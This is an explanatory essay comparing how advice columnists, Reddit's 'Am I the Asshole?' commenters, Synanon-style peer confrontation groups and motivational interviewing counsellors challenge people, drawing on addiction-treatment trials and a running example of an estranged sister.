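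Some columnists take decades to correct their views. Savage admits that he used to doubt that bisexual men existed and was slow to accept asexuality. Lederer told readers for years that marriage was forever, then began to soften. In 1975 a reader thanked her for a question she had often put to other women, "Would my life be better or worse without him?", which had given the reader the courage to file for divorce. A few months later Lederer announced her own divorce and admitted that the lady with all the answers did not have one for this. Columnists deserve credit for changing their minds, but doing so did not help the wives who had stayed because of the earlier columns.

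### A verdict from a crowd

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, thousands of strangers do the job of an advice columnist. A user describes a conflict and asks whether they behaved badly, and commenters reply with a label. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), YTA means that the person who posted is at fault, NTA that they are not, ESH that everyone is and NAH that nobody is. Commenters who need more facts to decide write INFO. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started the forum in 2013 to find out whether he had been wrong in an argument with female colleagues about the office temperature. By August 2026 it had 24.5 million members.

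Commenters on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum are less harsh than its name suggests. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted about 1.26 million verdicts on 7,500 posts. Some 57% were NTA ("not the asshole") and 30% were YTA ("you're the asshole"). The rest were NAH ("no assholes here") or ESH ("everyone sucks here"). Commenters found some fault with the poster, by choosing YTA or ESH, in about 36% of verdicts, which is probably more often than the poster's friends would have. Self-described men were more likely to be judged at fault than self-described women, though the counts don't establish whether the men had behaved worse.

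The forum's format would have made the sister ask whether she was wrong to tell her parents, instead of how to get an apology, so she would have questioned her own conduct before anyone else did. Someone would surely have replied "INFO" and asked whether she had spoken to her brother first. But the commenters decide who is to blame, and a verdict in her favour might not have helped her reconcile with her brother.

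A crowd also has an influence that one columnist lacks, because readers can see how many people agree. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 dilemmas from the forum and 2,159 participants. Each participant judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's users had agreed with them, without any of the arguments, and everyone judged again. Participants who saw this share changed their verdict or became less sure of it in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. Where they had room to become more confident, they did so in 25.9% of judgments, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

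So people can change their minds after learning only how many others hold a view, without hearing any new reason. The participants were judging strangers' quarrels, and someone whose own marriage is under discussion may be harder to sway. Chen and colleagues also warn that when people share a mistaken judgment, their confidence may protect it from correction. A poster who receives a thousand NTA ("not the asshole") verdicts on a slanted story faces that risk.

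### What the research leaves out

Researchers have studied what columnists write much more than what their advice does. Locher and Hoffmann describe how the columnist Lucy comes across as an expert by offering options, showing empathy and making jokes, among other habits. Kanervo and colleagues measured sentence lengths and compared opinions on marriage. Neither study followed the people who wrote in. Columnists themselves learn how their advice turned out from people who choose to send an update, and people whose lives went badly after they took the advice may be less willing to send one.

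For a student project at Wesleyan University, Blakeley (2026) collected 24,064 Dear Abby columns from 1964 to 2026 and had an AI model classify 100 per decade by whom the columnist expected to fix the problem. The results varied between decades, but the 2020s did not differ significantly from the 1960s in how often that person was a woman. Blakeley sees a lasting habit of making women responsible for relationships. A simpler explanation may be that a columnist can address only the person who wrote, so if most letters come from women, women will get most of the instructions, whatever the columnist thinks of their husbands. Counsellors on the Australian men's line could likewise address only the caller when men complained about their wives.

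New Statesman (2016) describes experiments by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv in which students answered questions, saw an adviser's answer and could then revise their own. They moved slightly towards the adviser's answer and became more accurate, but still gave much more weight to their first opinion. The further the adviser's view was from theirs, the more likely they were to ignore it. If letter-writers behave in the same way, the people who most need to hear that they are wrong will be the least likely to accept it. However, the questions had correct answers, and the students had not sought out the adviser. A reader who has trusted Hax for ten years may be more willing to listen to her.

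### Writing for an audience

Columnists also have to entertain, and those who spoke to Columbia Journalism Review put that ahead of helping. Their employers have reason to agree, since advice is one of the biggest drivers of paid memberships at Slate. Savage went further, telling Good Morning America that the "dirty secret" of the business is that "you're not trying to help anybody". He said that someone who really wanted to help would not publish the problem and would always answer the most extreme cases.

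Pressure to entertain can distort a columnist's verdict. Lavery told Griffith Review that he was always balancing the pleasure of telling someone off against trying to help, and that readers like to disapprove of a stranger. Strayed and Roshell found snide replies very tempting but thought them wrong. Hax defended her harshness in 2001 by saying that she was having fun laughing at herself and at the reader, and that she could be compassionate when someone was in obvious pain. That defence relies heavily on her ability to recognise pain in a few paragraphs from someone who may be hiding it.

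The best defence is that the audience gets help too. A caller to The Kojo Nnamdi Show kept a file of Hax's columns to read aloud at her support group for families of addicts. Nobody in the group had written the letters, and a dull column would never have reached them. This justifies printing the column, but it doesn't show that the letter writer got a good answer.

Columnists also choose which letters to answer by how entertaining the result will be. Hax receives hundreds of letters a week and keeps those that she starts answering in her head as she reads. She skips those to which she could only reply with something like "get therapy". If withholding a judgment fails the person who asked for it, columnists fail nearly everyone who writes to them, including some who may be in the worst trouble.

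## The case for blunt confrontation between peers, and the trials that tested it

Columnists give verdicts to people who ask for them, but some peer recovery groups have told members what was wrong with them whether or not they asked. These groups argue that people who deceive themselves won't ask, because they don't know they need to. They also argue that someone who used to tell the same lies will recognise them, and has a duty to the other person to say so.

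According to White and Miller's (2007) history of the method and review of its research, *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout supplied much of the theory in the 1940s and 1950s. Tiebout believed that alcoholics could not see themselves accurately. In his view, years of denial and blaming others had let them keep drinking and still think well of themselves, and nothing would change until that defence collapsed. Vernon Johnson, a clergyman who wrote an influential book on alcoholism in 1973, said more bluntly that the alcoholic "is not in touch with reality".

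If this is right, Rogers's method fails at the first step because the client does not know what hurts, and a sympathetic listener only lets a drinker practise his excuses. Treatment programmes of the time also warned families against "enabling", or covering for a drinker and so sparing him the consequences that might have made him stop. By the same reasoning, a helper who listens kindly and says nothing is also enabling him.

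### Alcoholics Anonymous and the Game

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), the best-known peer recovery group, does not confront members who are trying to stop drinking. It discourages "crosstalk", meaning comments on what another member has said. In the 1930s and 1940s, members gave no feedback or advice after hearing someone's story, and responded with a similar story of their own. A newcomer might well hear his own excuses in these stories without anyone telling him that he was lying to himself.

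Charles Dederich had been sober in AA for less than a year when he started a weekly discussion for alcoholics in Ocean Park, California, in January 1958. His meetings were as loud and foul-mouthed as he was. Heroin addicts began to come too, and some got clean for the first time in years. After a quarrel with local AA groups that September, Dederich and his followers left and founded Synanon, a community in which former addicts lived together and treated each other. Clark (2014), in *Therapeutic Communities and the Cultural Politics of Addiction Treatment, 1958-1974*, writes that Synanon radicalised AA's principles. Synanon also had little competition, since an addict's other choices were federal penitentiaries and hospital detoxification units.

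Synanon's main method was the Game. According to the magazine Cabinet (2012), a dozen or so addicts sat in a circle, and one started criticising another's appearance, behaviour or character. As soon as the target tried to defend himself, the others joined in. Dederich encouraged them to swear, and his slogan was "talk dirty and live clean". Players were supposed to drop the tough image they had needed on the street and get rid of their anger inside the Game, so that they could behave responsibly outside it. The theory behind such group pressure, according to a brochure Clark quotes from one of the many later treatment centres, is that former addicts push a newcomer into behaving like a grown-up, and with enough repetition mature thoughts and feelings follow.

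Synanon's members knew each other far better than a columnist or helpline volunteer can know the people they help. They shared houses and jobs, so a player who called someone lazy had probably seen him at work. Anyone who attacked others could expect to be attacked another day. White and Miller write that members also supported each other as intensely as they fought. David Deitch, a leader of the movement that grew out of Synanon, later complained that other programmes copied the attacks without the affection and ended up with little more than a "verbal fistfight".

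Imagine that the woman who wrote about her brother joins a group of people who have fallen out with their families. If the group plays by Synanon's rules, another member might tell her:

> You keep saying that somebody had to. I said that too when I told my father about my sister's drinking, and it was rubbish. I loved being the good child for once, and so did you. You didn't go to your brother first, because he might have sorted it out and then you'd have had nothing to tell. Now you want him to crawl back and thank you. Stop whining about your birthday and admit what you did.

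In a group that follows AA's custom, the same member would talk only about herself:

> I told my father about my sister's drinking, and for a long time I said that somebody had to. She stopped speaking to me, and I waited for her to come round. It took me two years to see that I had enjoyed being the good child for once. I wrote and told her so, and months later she answered.

The second reply keeps nearly everything of value in the first without making claims about motives the speaker can't know. The sister can decide for herself whether the story fits. A Synanon member would object that she will decide it doesn't, because people who are good at excuses can hear a hundred such stories without recognising themselves. This objection is fair, and it is the main reason to prefer the Game.

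Some of Synanon's descendants have moved towards AA's approach. Therapeutic communities are residential programmes in which people with addictions or other troubles help to treat each other, and many still aim to confront residents with how others see them. *Reality confrontation*, a Loughborough University study of conversations in such communities, reports that residents often challenge each other by describing their own experience, and that experienced staff tell anecdotes with a lesson. The warm line workers Pudlinski studied similarly told callers how they themselves had handled the same problem.

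### Who stayed at Synanon

Maillet (1972), a US Army officer, spent ten days at Synanon to find out whether the army could use its methods on soldiers with drug and alcohol problems. He talked with more than a hundred members and watched ten Games over about thirty hours. He concluded that Synanon helped many people give up addiction and crime, and that some with severe disorders became remarkably responsible.

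But Maillet mainly met people it had worked for, or who at least had not yet left. Synanon's survey of people admitted over a recent four-month period found that half had left within a month and only a third were still there after six months. About 1,800 people lived in Synanon when he visited, and roughly ten times as many had passed through in its fourteen years. Nobody had compared those who left with similar addicts who never came. The people who stayed may have been unusually determined to stop or able to tolerate abuse.

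The community that was supposed to make the attacks bearable also changed. In the mid-1970s Dederich began to set strict rules for members' lives, including rules about children and changing partners. Synanon declared itself a church, cut itself off from outsiders and formed an armed force called the Imperial Marines, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Synanon Church*. These changes show how much the Game depended on the people in charge, since a member who has learned to treat his own objections as denial would find it hard to object to his leaders. They don't prove that the Game failed as a treatment.

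### How the method spread

By the mid-1970s more than 500 American treatment programmes had modelled themselves on Synanon. White and Miller argue that confrontation became more dangerous as it spread, because of three changes in who confronted whom.

Synanon's founders had worked with hardened street addicts, but later programmes used their techniques on more fragile people, including adolescents, people with severe mental illness and people with milder problems. As well as using harsh words, early therapeutic communities had shaved members' heads, or made them wear a nappy or a sign saying they were babies. A forty-year-old heroin addict who has been to prison several times might shrug this off, but a depressed sixteen-year-old who already thinks she is worthless may believe what the group tells her.

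Confrontation also went from mutual to one-way. In the Game a newcomer could confront a longtime member, but in a clinic the counsellor confronts and the client has to accept it. White and Miller quote a 1983 Wall Street Journal report about a company's medical director who surprised an executive with a room full of critical colleagues and a threat of dismissal. When the man denied having a drinking problem, the doctor told him, "Shut up and listen," and said that alcoholics are liars.

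Finally, courts, prisons and employers made confrontation compulsory. Someone on probation can't walk out the way half of Synanon's newcomers did. *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners*, which tests a questionnaire on how criminal justice workers respond to clients, gives an example. A 22-year-old man wants to stay sober but lives with his brother, who drinks all the time, and can't afford to move out. The confrontational reply is a warning that "your brother is not going to be doing your time for you". That is true, but it doesn't help him find somewhere to live, and he has to keep seeing the person who said it.

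Maillet's report suggests that these shifts had already started inside Synanon. Some members joined as a condition of probation or as an alternative to prison, and children of six and seven took part in some of the Games he watched. So even in 1972, Synanon was not entirely a voluntary community of tough equals.

Hazelden, a treatment centre in Minnesota, is a rare example of an institution that adopted confrontation and then publicly gave it up. In 1967 it began putting patients who had come back for more treatment in a "hot seat" in the middle of their group. The other patients assessed them against a list of 23 items, 22 of which were defects of character. By the mid-1970s every unit did this. Later in the decade staff stopped the practice in the women's units because they considered it too harsh. In the men's units they added good qualities to the list, moved the chair back into the circle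 and renamed it the "love seat". In 1985 Hazelden told other professionals, "It's true that we once used confrontation. But we found a better way."

Others were slower to change their minds. In a 2001 survey of treatment staff, 46% agreed that programmes should use confrontation more.

### What the trials found

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with alcohol or drug problems. The table lists four of the trials they describe, in which researchers assigned people to treatments at random.

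| Place and year | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic near Bergen, Norway, 1972 | 46 patients with alcoholism | Usual treatment, with or without an intensive encounter group | No significant difference in drinking after six months |
| Minimum-security prison, 1979 | 150 inmates | Daily two-hour confrontational groups, or ordinary prison conditions | No better on drinking, drug use, work or arrests over a year, and lower self-esteem |
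| Canada, 1983 | 100 offenders with alcohol or drug problems | Eight weeks of confrontational group therapy, or the institution's usual treatment | No better overall, and more reoffending among people with low self-esteem |
| Veterans' hospital in Dallas, 1992 | 137 older patients with alcohol problems | A programme that confronted patients with their failures, or one with empathic staff that built self-esteem | Abstinence after a year more than twice as common in the empathic programme |

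The Canadian result supports White and Miller's worry about fragile people, because the offenders harmed were those who already thought badly of themselves. In another trial, in 1978, four times as many people dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioural one. In 1971 researchers showed alcoholic patients videotapes of themselves drunk, and 56% dropped out of treatment, compared with 10% of a control group.

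Many of these trials were small enough to miss a modest benefit. The Dallas programmes also differed in other ways, so confrontation may not explain the whole gap. But if confrontation worked as well as its supporters believed, some of the trials should have shown it, as several of the researchers had expected.

One later trial did favour a treatment that some people called confrontational. Romanian doctors filmed patients during delirium tremens, a dangerous confusion that can set in when heavy drinkers stop drinking. After the patients recovered, the doctors showed them the film and explained the symptoms. These patients relapsed less than others, but the researcher who gave the treatment also collected all the follow-up data, and so knew who had received it. White and Miller suggest that a calm explanation differs greatly from an attack, even if both make a person look at something unpleasant.

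Miller had a stake in the question because he co-founded motivational interviewing, a rival method, and helped run two of the most important trials in the review. But other researchers ran most of the remaining trials, and those trials support the same conclusion.

In the first of Miller's two trials, *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), he and two colleagues offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up of their drinking. They randomly assigned the drinkers to confrontational counselling, the client-centred style that Rogers developed, or a waiting list. The same counsellors used both styles. White and Miller report that drinking fell by 69% with client-centred counselling and by 41% with confrontation. With so few people in each group, chance could easily have produced that difference, and the original paper states that the styles did not differ in their overall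 effect on drinking.

So the trial doesn't show that the confrontational style was worse overall. Even the people who got it drank much less afterwards, perhaps because both styles came with the same check-up, and two conversations about drinking may do some good whatever the counsellor's style.

The researchers also listened to tapes of the sessions and counted how often the counsellors confronted their clients. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of .65. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), that is strong for research on counselling, and White and Miller give it a lot of weight. But clients were randomly assigned only to a counselling style, and the counsellors decided how often to confront them. They may have been most confrontational with clients who were drinking heavily or brushing the subject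 aside, and those clients might have been drinking more a year later whatever anyone said.

### The family meeting that most families never held

Vernon Johnson turned confrontation into a method for families. A counsellor coaches the relatives and friends of a drinker who refuses treatment. They then surprise him with a meeting, tell him one after another how his drinking has affected them, and ask him to get help. Some also say what they will do if he refuses. The former First Lady Betty Ford entered treatment in 1978 after a meeting like this, which made the method famous.

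The second trial, *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems* (Miller, 1999), tested the Johnson method with 130 relatives and others close to a drinker. Each received 12 hours of one of three kinds of counselling. Some prepared for the Johnson meeting. Some got help to take part in Al-Anon, the fellowship for families of alcoholics. The rest learned practical skills for changing how they dealt with the drinker at home, an approach called community reinforcement and family training. Over the following year, 64% of the drinkers whose relatives learned these skills entered treatment, compared with 30% for the Johnson method and 13% for Al-Anon.

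The Johnson method did badly mainly because 70% of the people who prepared for the meeting never held it. An earlier study had found almost the same thing, with 71% of families backing out. In the 1999 trial, 75% of those who held the meeting got the drinker into treatment, a result that White and Miller leave out of their review. This favours the method, but if the three groups were about equal in size, the result rests on about 13 families. Those families also felt able to go ahead, perhaps because they had reason to think that the drinker would give in.

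For a relative deciding what to do, the 30% figure is more useful than the 75%, because nobody can know at the start whether they will lose their nerve. The trial measured who entered treatment, not who stopped drinking. It is also a weak test of confrontation between peers, because most relatives have not been addicted themselves.

Researchers have also tested the peers' claim to special authority, and White and Miller report a consistent finding that counsellors who have recovered from addiction are neither more nor less effective than others. Skill in listening did make a difference. In a 1980 study, nine counsellors delivered the same treatment for problem drinking. Before anyone knew the results, supervisors ranked the counsellors by how accurately they understood their clients. Six months later, all of the top-ranked counsellor's clients had improved, compared with 25% of the bottom-ranked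 counsellor's.

These results leave Synanon's claim partly untested. None of the trials in the review randomly assigned people to live for months in a community where members all attack one another. Most tested groups or sessions inside hospitals, clinics and prisons. A defender of the Game can fairly say that researchers tested an imitation, but most people received the imitation, and no trial has shown that the original worked.

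### How confrontation can produce denial

For years, counsellors who confronted addicts believed that nearly all of them were in denial. White and Miller looked for evidence that addicts have a characteristic set of defences and found none. One study found that patients with more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better.

White and Miller argue that confrontation creates much of the denial counsellors think they are discovering. Most people defend themselves when someone accuses or insults them. A counsellor who expects denial accuses the client, the client argues, and the counsellor takes the argument as proof of denial and pushes harder. Counsellors who work this way will encounter denial in almost everyone and seldom see how the same people behave when nobody is attacking them.

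Suppose the sister really did beg her brother for weeks to tell their parents himself, and spoke up only when they were about to guarantee his loan. When the group accuses her of enjoying telling them, she will explain this. But a person making excuses would say the same thing, and under the rules of the Game, everyone else can join in when she defends herself. If she gives way and confesses, the group takes that as proof too. Since the group treats both answers as confirming the accusation, it can't find out that it was wrong.

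Experiments support part of this account. White and Miller cite a 1985 study in which counsellors alternated between confrontation and supportive listening within a single session, and the client's resistance rose and fell with the switches. In the 1993 trial, clients with a confrontational counsellor resisted significantly more, and those who resisted more did worse a year later. But some clients may have resisted because they never meant to change.

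An angry "no" from someone under attack is therefore very poor evidence of self-deception. Addicts may still deceive themselves, and many recovered drinkers, who are well placed to know, say that they did.

White recalled in Chestnut Health Systems' *Recovery Rising Excerpt* (2018) that he received many messages of thanks for the review, some from counsellors who said it was making them rethink their methods. He suspected that many other readers disliked it.

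### Polcin's reply

Douglas Polcin, a researcher at the Alcohol Research Group in California, thinks critics of confrontation have defined it too narrowly. He defines it as a warning about the harm that drinking or drug use may do. By that definition, a sister who tells her brother "You'll lose the children if you carry on" is confronting him, even if she says it gently.

Polcin surveyed 323 people entering residential recovery homes, where people trying to stay sober live together. About 80% had received at least one such warning, most often from family or friends. They generally found the warnings supportive, whoever gave them. The heaviest users and those who expected staying sober to be hard found them most helpful.

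He and his colleagues then interviewed people about what had made confrontation helpful or harmful. *Understanding the context of confrontation* (Mulia, Polcin and Jones, 2009) drew on 40 interviews with drinkers and drug users in Northern California, and a fuller analysis of 38 interviews followed in 2012. A warning helped when it seemed justified and came from someone the person trusted and respected, and when it came with hope or practical help. People took it best when they were already tired of using. Warnings hurt when they were openly hostile, came in the middle of a long-running quarrel, or came from someone who seemed to be a hypocrite. The complaint about hypocrisy concerns standing, the right to criticise a particular person, which a critic can lack even when the criticism is true. Blunt, persistent confrontation had helped some of the people interviewed and not others.

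These findings fit the peers' position better than the trials do. Mulia and colleagues found that people cared whether the person confronting them knew about addiction, and Synanon's members based their authority on that knowledge. But Deitch thought other programmes had left out respect, concern and practical help when they copied the Game.

Polcin disagrees with White and Miller less than it seems, because they use "confrontation" to mean different things. A caring warning from a trusted friend challenges what the person is doing, but it need not be the blunt criticism that the trials tested. Evidence that people welcome such warnings therefore does not support the hot seat. White and Miller still recommend "confronting" as a goal, by which they mean helping people come face to face with their situation. They note that heavy drinkers cut down after receiving a letter that compared their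 drinking with other people's.

The residents' answers also cannot show that the warnings worked. Everyone in the survey had made it to a recovery home, and people whom a warning had driven away from their families or back to drinking were much less likely to be there. Those who answered had since decided to get sober, and may have come to see a warning they resented at the time as kind. Even if they remembered it accurately, a person can feel supported by a warning and keep drinking, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people whom nobody had warned. If warnings help mainly when people are already tired of using, as Mulia and colleagues' finding about timing suggests, some of those people may have been about to stop anyway.

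More recent work with families has not settled whether confrontation helps. *Relatives’ Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use*, a study of older drinkers, calls the earlier findings mixed. Its own results suggest that it is important for drinkers to face their drinking and its consequences, and that a relative or professional can help them do so. But it also cites research in which older people preferred therapists who did not confront them.

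## The case for drawing the challenge out of the person

A drinker will find it harder to argue with something he has just said himself than with a warning from his wife or his counsellor. Motivational interviewing builds on this. Its practitioners agree with columnists and peer groups that many people need to hear a challenge, but they want people to do most of the challenging themselves.

William Miller, who ran the trials of confrontational counselling and of the Johnson meeting, worked out the method almost by accident. As Miller and Rose recount in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), he was on sabbatical in Bergen, Norway, when some young psychologists asked him to act out how he would respond to their clients. They kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he did. In answering, he realised he had been following rules without knowing it, and he published them in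 1983. The main rule was that the client, not the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change.

Motivational interviewing keeps Carl Rogers's warmth but gives up his neutrality. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for addiction and mental health, calls it more directive than purely person-centred counselling because the counsellor steers the conversation towards a particular change. The client still has to choose that change as a goal.

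### How the method works

Most people who should change something already partly want to. Counsellors expect to hear both "change talk", a client's remarks in favour of change, and "sustain talk", remarks against it. If the counsellor argues for change, the client is likely to argue against it. So the counsellor first resists the "righting reflex", the urge to correct people and tell them what to do. In one of SAMHSA's teaching dialogues, a man whose wife worries about his drinking says he doesn't think he's an alcoholic. When the counsellor proposes an assessment to find out, the man objects that this isn't what he came for. In the better version, the counsellor suggests that the man doesn't think he's that badly off but wonders if he is overdoing it, and the man agrees.

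That reply is a double-sided reflection, which puts both halves of a person's doubt into one sentence. SAMHSA advises counsellors to join the halves with "and" and to put the reason for change last, presumably because people tend to answer what they heard most recently. Any reflection is also a guess at what the person means, since a client who says "I drink because I am lonely" may have lost his wife or may find it hard to make friends. The counsellor offers the likelier meaning and drops it if the client says no.

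Counsellors may give information and even advice, but they ask permission first and afterwards ask what the client makes of it. The psychologist Theresa Moyers teaches this as "Ask–Tell–Ask" in AAAP's *Client centered therapy skills and Treatment Engagement*, a webinar for addiction psychiatrists. Asking permission partly addresses Rogers's worry that independent people reject advice.

A counsellor challenges a client most strongly by asking what the client values and then how their behaviour fits with it. Some counsellors have clients sort a pack of cards with a value printed on each. The conflict has to be between the client's own values and conduct, because a wife's or a court's disapproval won't have the same effect. The conflict can also bring up guilt and shame, and a client who sees too wide a gap may decide that change is hopeless.

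Whenever the client gives a reason for changing, the counsellor reflects it, asks for an example and later includes it in a summary. The client hears the reason three times, once from themselves and twice from the counsellor. Planning starts only when the client sounds ready.

### The sister talks to a counsellor

Suppose the woman who wrote about her brother sees a counsellor instead. She has just said that somebody had to tell their parents, and that her brother owes her an apology.

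| Move | What the counsellor says | What the sister answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the urge to correct | "You were worried about him, and since then you've had four months of silence." | "Yes. And I'm the one who keeps ringing." |
| Open question | "What has it been like without him?" | "Horrible. He's the person I ring when something funny happens." |
| Reflecting both sides | "You feel he has treated you badly, and you miss him." | "I do miss him. I'd almost settle for a normal phone call." |
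| Asking permission before giving information | "May I mention something about debt? People who hide it are often ashamed, and some avoid whoever found out. I don't know if he's like that. What do you think?" | "He could hardly look at me. He asked me to give him until the end of the month." |
| Setting what she does beside what she values | "What sort of sister would you like to be to him? And how does waiting for an apology fit with that?" | "Someone he can come to in a mess. So not very well, I suppose." |
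| Strengthening her own reasons | "You'd like him to be able to trust you again. Why does that matter to you now?" | "Because one day it'll just be the two of us. I think I should write to him." |

The counsellor never tells her that she did anything wrong, but she ends up questioning both her conduct and her plan. She also mentions her brother's request for more time, which neither the columnist nor the listening volunteer could have known about.

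The sister in this example gives the answers the counsellor needs. A real sister might say that a good sister makes her brother face facts, and the counsellor would have to reflect that too. The method also depends on getting answers, so a columnist who prints only one reply can use its questions but can't adjust them.

### Understanding before challenging

Other schools of counselling also put listening and understanding before challenge. In his textbook *The Skilled Helper*, first published in 1975, Gerard Egan tells helpers to earn the right to challenge a client by understanding them first. He also tells them to challenge tentatively, encourage clients to challenge themselves and accept being challenged in return. Clara Hill's *Helping Skills* divides the work into exploration, insight and action, and puts challenges in the insight stage, after the helper has listened.

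Egan and Hill let the helper state the contradiction. After hearing the sister out, a helper trained in their methods might say, "You want him back, but you won't make a move until he apologises." A motivational interviewer would rather ask a question that leads her to say it herself. Some crisis lines use collaborative problem-solving, in which helper and caller define the problem and plan the next steps together.

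Egan's rule is about when a helper has the right to challenge someone, but it is also practical, because a helper who has listened is less likely to challenge something that isn't true. It is less clear how much understanding is enough. A volunteer on a 16-minute call may never reach that point, and a columnist has no chance to. Columnists would answer that the reader gave them the right by asking for advice.

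Marsha Linehan, an American psychologist, developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who repeatedly harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Many of them took a therapy devoted to change as criticism and got angry or left, but one devoted to acceptance didn't relieve their misery. Linehan's therapists therefore combine acceptance with a push for change, often in the same sentence. They look for the part of a reaction that makes sense and validate only that part. A therapist might tell the sister, "Of course his silence hurts, and ringing him every day is making him less likely to pick up." The therapist supplies the challenge, sometimes quite bluntly, rather than waiting for the client to find it.

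Linehan and her colleagues compared this pairing with validation alone in a small trial published in 2002. The 23 women were dependent on heroin and had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions. Some received dialectical behaviour therapy. The others received a therapy based on validation, together with a twelve-step programme like that of Alcoholics Anonymous. Everyone in the validation group stayed in treatment, compared with 64% of those in dialectical behaviour therapy. Opiate use fell in both groups, but it rose again in the validation group during the last four months of the year-long treatment. With so few women, this is only weak evidence that the treatment people are most likely to stay in may not be the one with the longest-lasting benefits.

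### Do people talk themselves into changing?

Miller and Rose propose that a skilled counsellor gets clients to voice more reasons for change, that these reasons build into a commitment, and that the commitment leads to different behaviour. They think the counsellor's empathy also helps directly.

The first step has good support. In the 1993 comparison of counselling styles, clients voiced about twice as much change talk with the reflective style as with the confrontational one. Clients were randomly assigned to a style, so the style probably caused the difference.

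Miller's team twice counted clients' remarks in favour of change and found no relation to what the clients did later. The linguist Paul Amrhein then spent three years studying recordings from a trial with drug users. He found that clients whose commitment to stopping grew stronger during the session were more likely to be abstinent over the following year. Among clients who did badly, commitment dropped when the counsellor presented their test results, and again when the counsellor asked them to agree to a plan. The counsellors were following a manual, written by Miller, that required both steps in a single session. He and Rose now say that a skilled counsellor would not have pressed on when a client wavered.

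Amrhein found this pattern after simpler measures had failed, in a trial where motivational interviewing had not improved results overall. A later study of gamblers confirmed that commitment predicted change. But among drinkers in a hospital emergency department, statements that they were able to change predicted less drinking, while statements of commitment did not.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more of the method's techniques heard more change talk (a correlation of .55), but also more sustain talk (.40). The correlations were weaker for proportions. Counsellors who kept more closely to the method heard a slightly higher share of change talk (.11), and clients with a higher share later cut down slightly more (.16), a correlation that accounts for less than 3%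 of the variation between people.

Sustain talk predicted worse results (.19), while the amount of change talk on its own did not reliably predict results. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, also points to the importance of reducing sustain talk. Counsellors may help more by not provoking people into defending what they do than by drawing out their reasons for stopping. A simpler explanation is that people who intend to go on drinking tend to say so. Miller and Rose admit that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to produce change, and they suspect that change talk is often a sign of a decision the person has already made privately.

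### Empathy and the sound of empathy

The evidence that a counsellor's empathy helps looks stronger at first. In the 1980 study of nine counsellors, the correlation between a counsellor's empathy and clients' drinking was .82 after six months and still .51 after two years. For psychotherapy in general, *Empathy* (2011), by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, reports a correlation of .31 between empathy and results across 59 samples and 3,599 clients. Ratings by clients and observers predicted results better than therapists' ratings of themselves. Some clients may rate a therapist as understanding because they are getting better, but that explains the observers' ratings less easily.

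Magill and colleagues nevertheless found no direct link between empathy and later behaviour in motivational interviewing. They point out that researchers closely supervise counsellors in trials, so nearly all the counsellors were empathic enough and there was little difference to measure. That explanation is plausible, but this half of Miller and Rose's theory remains unconfirmed.

Empathic phrases such as "It sounds as if you're hurt" aren't enough by themselves. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between therapists' use of reflections and how well therapy worked. They argue that therapists have to offer a reflection at the right moment and adjust it when the client says it is wrong. Volunteers can learn the phrases in an afternoon but need longer to learn when to use them.

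### How much difference it makes

*Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, is the largest recent review of the method for alcohol and drug use. It covers 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people. The figures below give the difference between groups in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour motivational interviewing. A difference of 0.20 means that about 58% of the people who had motivational interviewing did better than the average person in the comparison group. An asterisk marks results that are also consistent with no difference.

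| Compared with | Straight after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback without counselling | no data | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

So the method works better than doing nothing, at least for a while, and about as well as other treatments. Cochrane has moderate confidence at best in these figures, because 69 of the trials had a high risk of bias. Thirty of the trials used a single session, and some sessions lasted only ten minutes, so the method could fit into a helpline call.

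Later reviews of narrower questions found similar results. Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, examined 97 trials. People in programmes that included the method walked about 1,300 more steps a day than those in comparison groups. The advantage disappeared when the comparison programme was equally intensive, so the extra attention may explain the difference. *Motivational interviewing increases physical activity for adults with low back pain*, a review of eight trials, reports a larger effect on activity (0.57) than most reviews do, but no effect on pain.

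Most of these trials concern drinking, drugs or exercise, where researchers can measure behaviour and nearly everyone agrees what counts as improvement. They provide little evidence on whether the method helps a woman who has fallen out with her brother.

### Warmth without direction

Douglas Polcin, who defends warnings from friends and family, thinks the success of motivational interviewing has created a new problem. In *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* (2006), he argues that many practitioners adopted its empathy but neglected its direction because Miller designed it as an alternative to confrontation. Such a counsellor would stop after the second row of the sister's conversation, and the sister would feel understood and go home to wait for her apology. Polcin wants counsellors to give warnings too, and considers them part of the method.

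Research on training gives some support to the idea that practitioners learn less than they think. Miller and Rose report that clinicians left a workshop convinced they had mastered the method, but recordings showed only modest changes in their practice, and their clients talked no differently. Clinicians improved more when someone listened to their sessions and coached them. These findings show that many clinicians practise the method badly, but not whether direction is the part they leave out.

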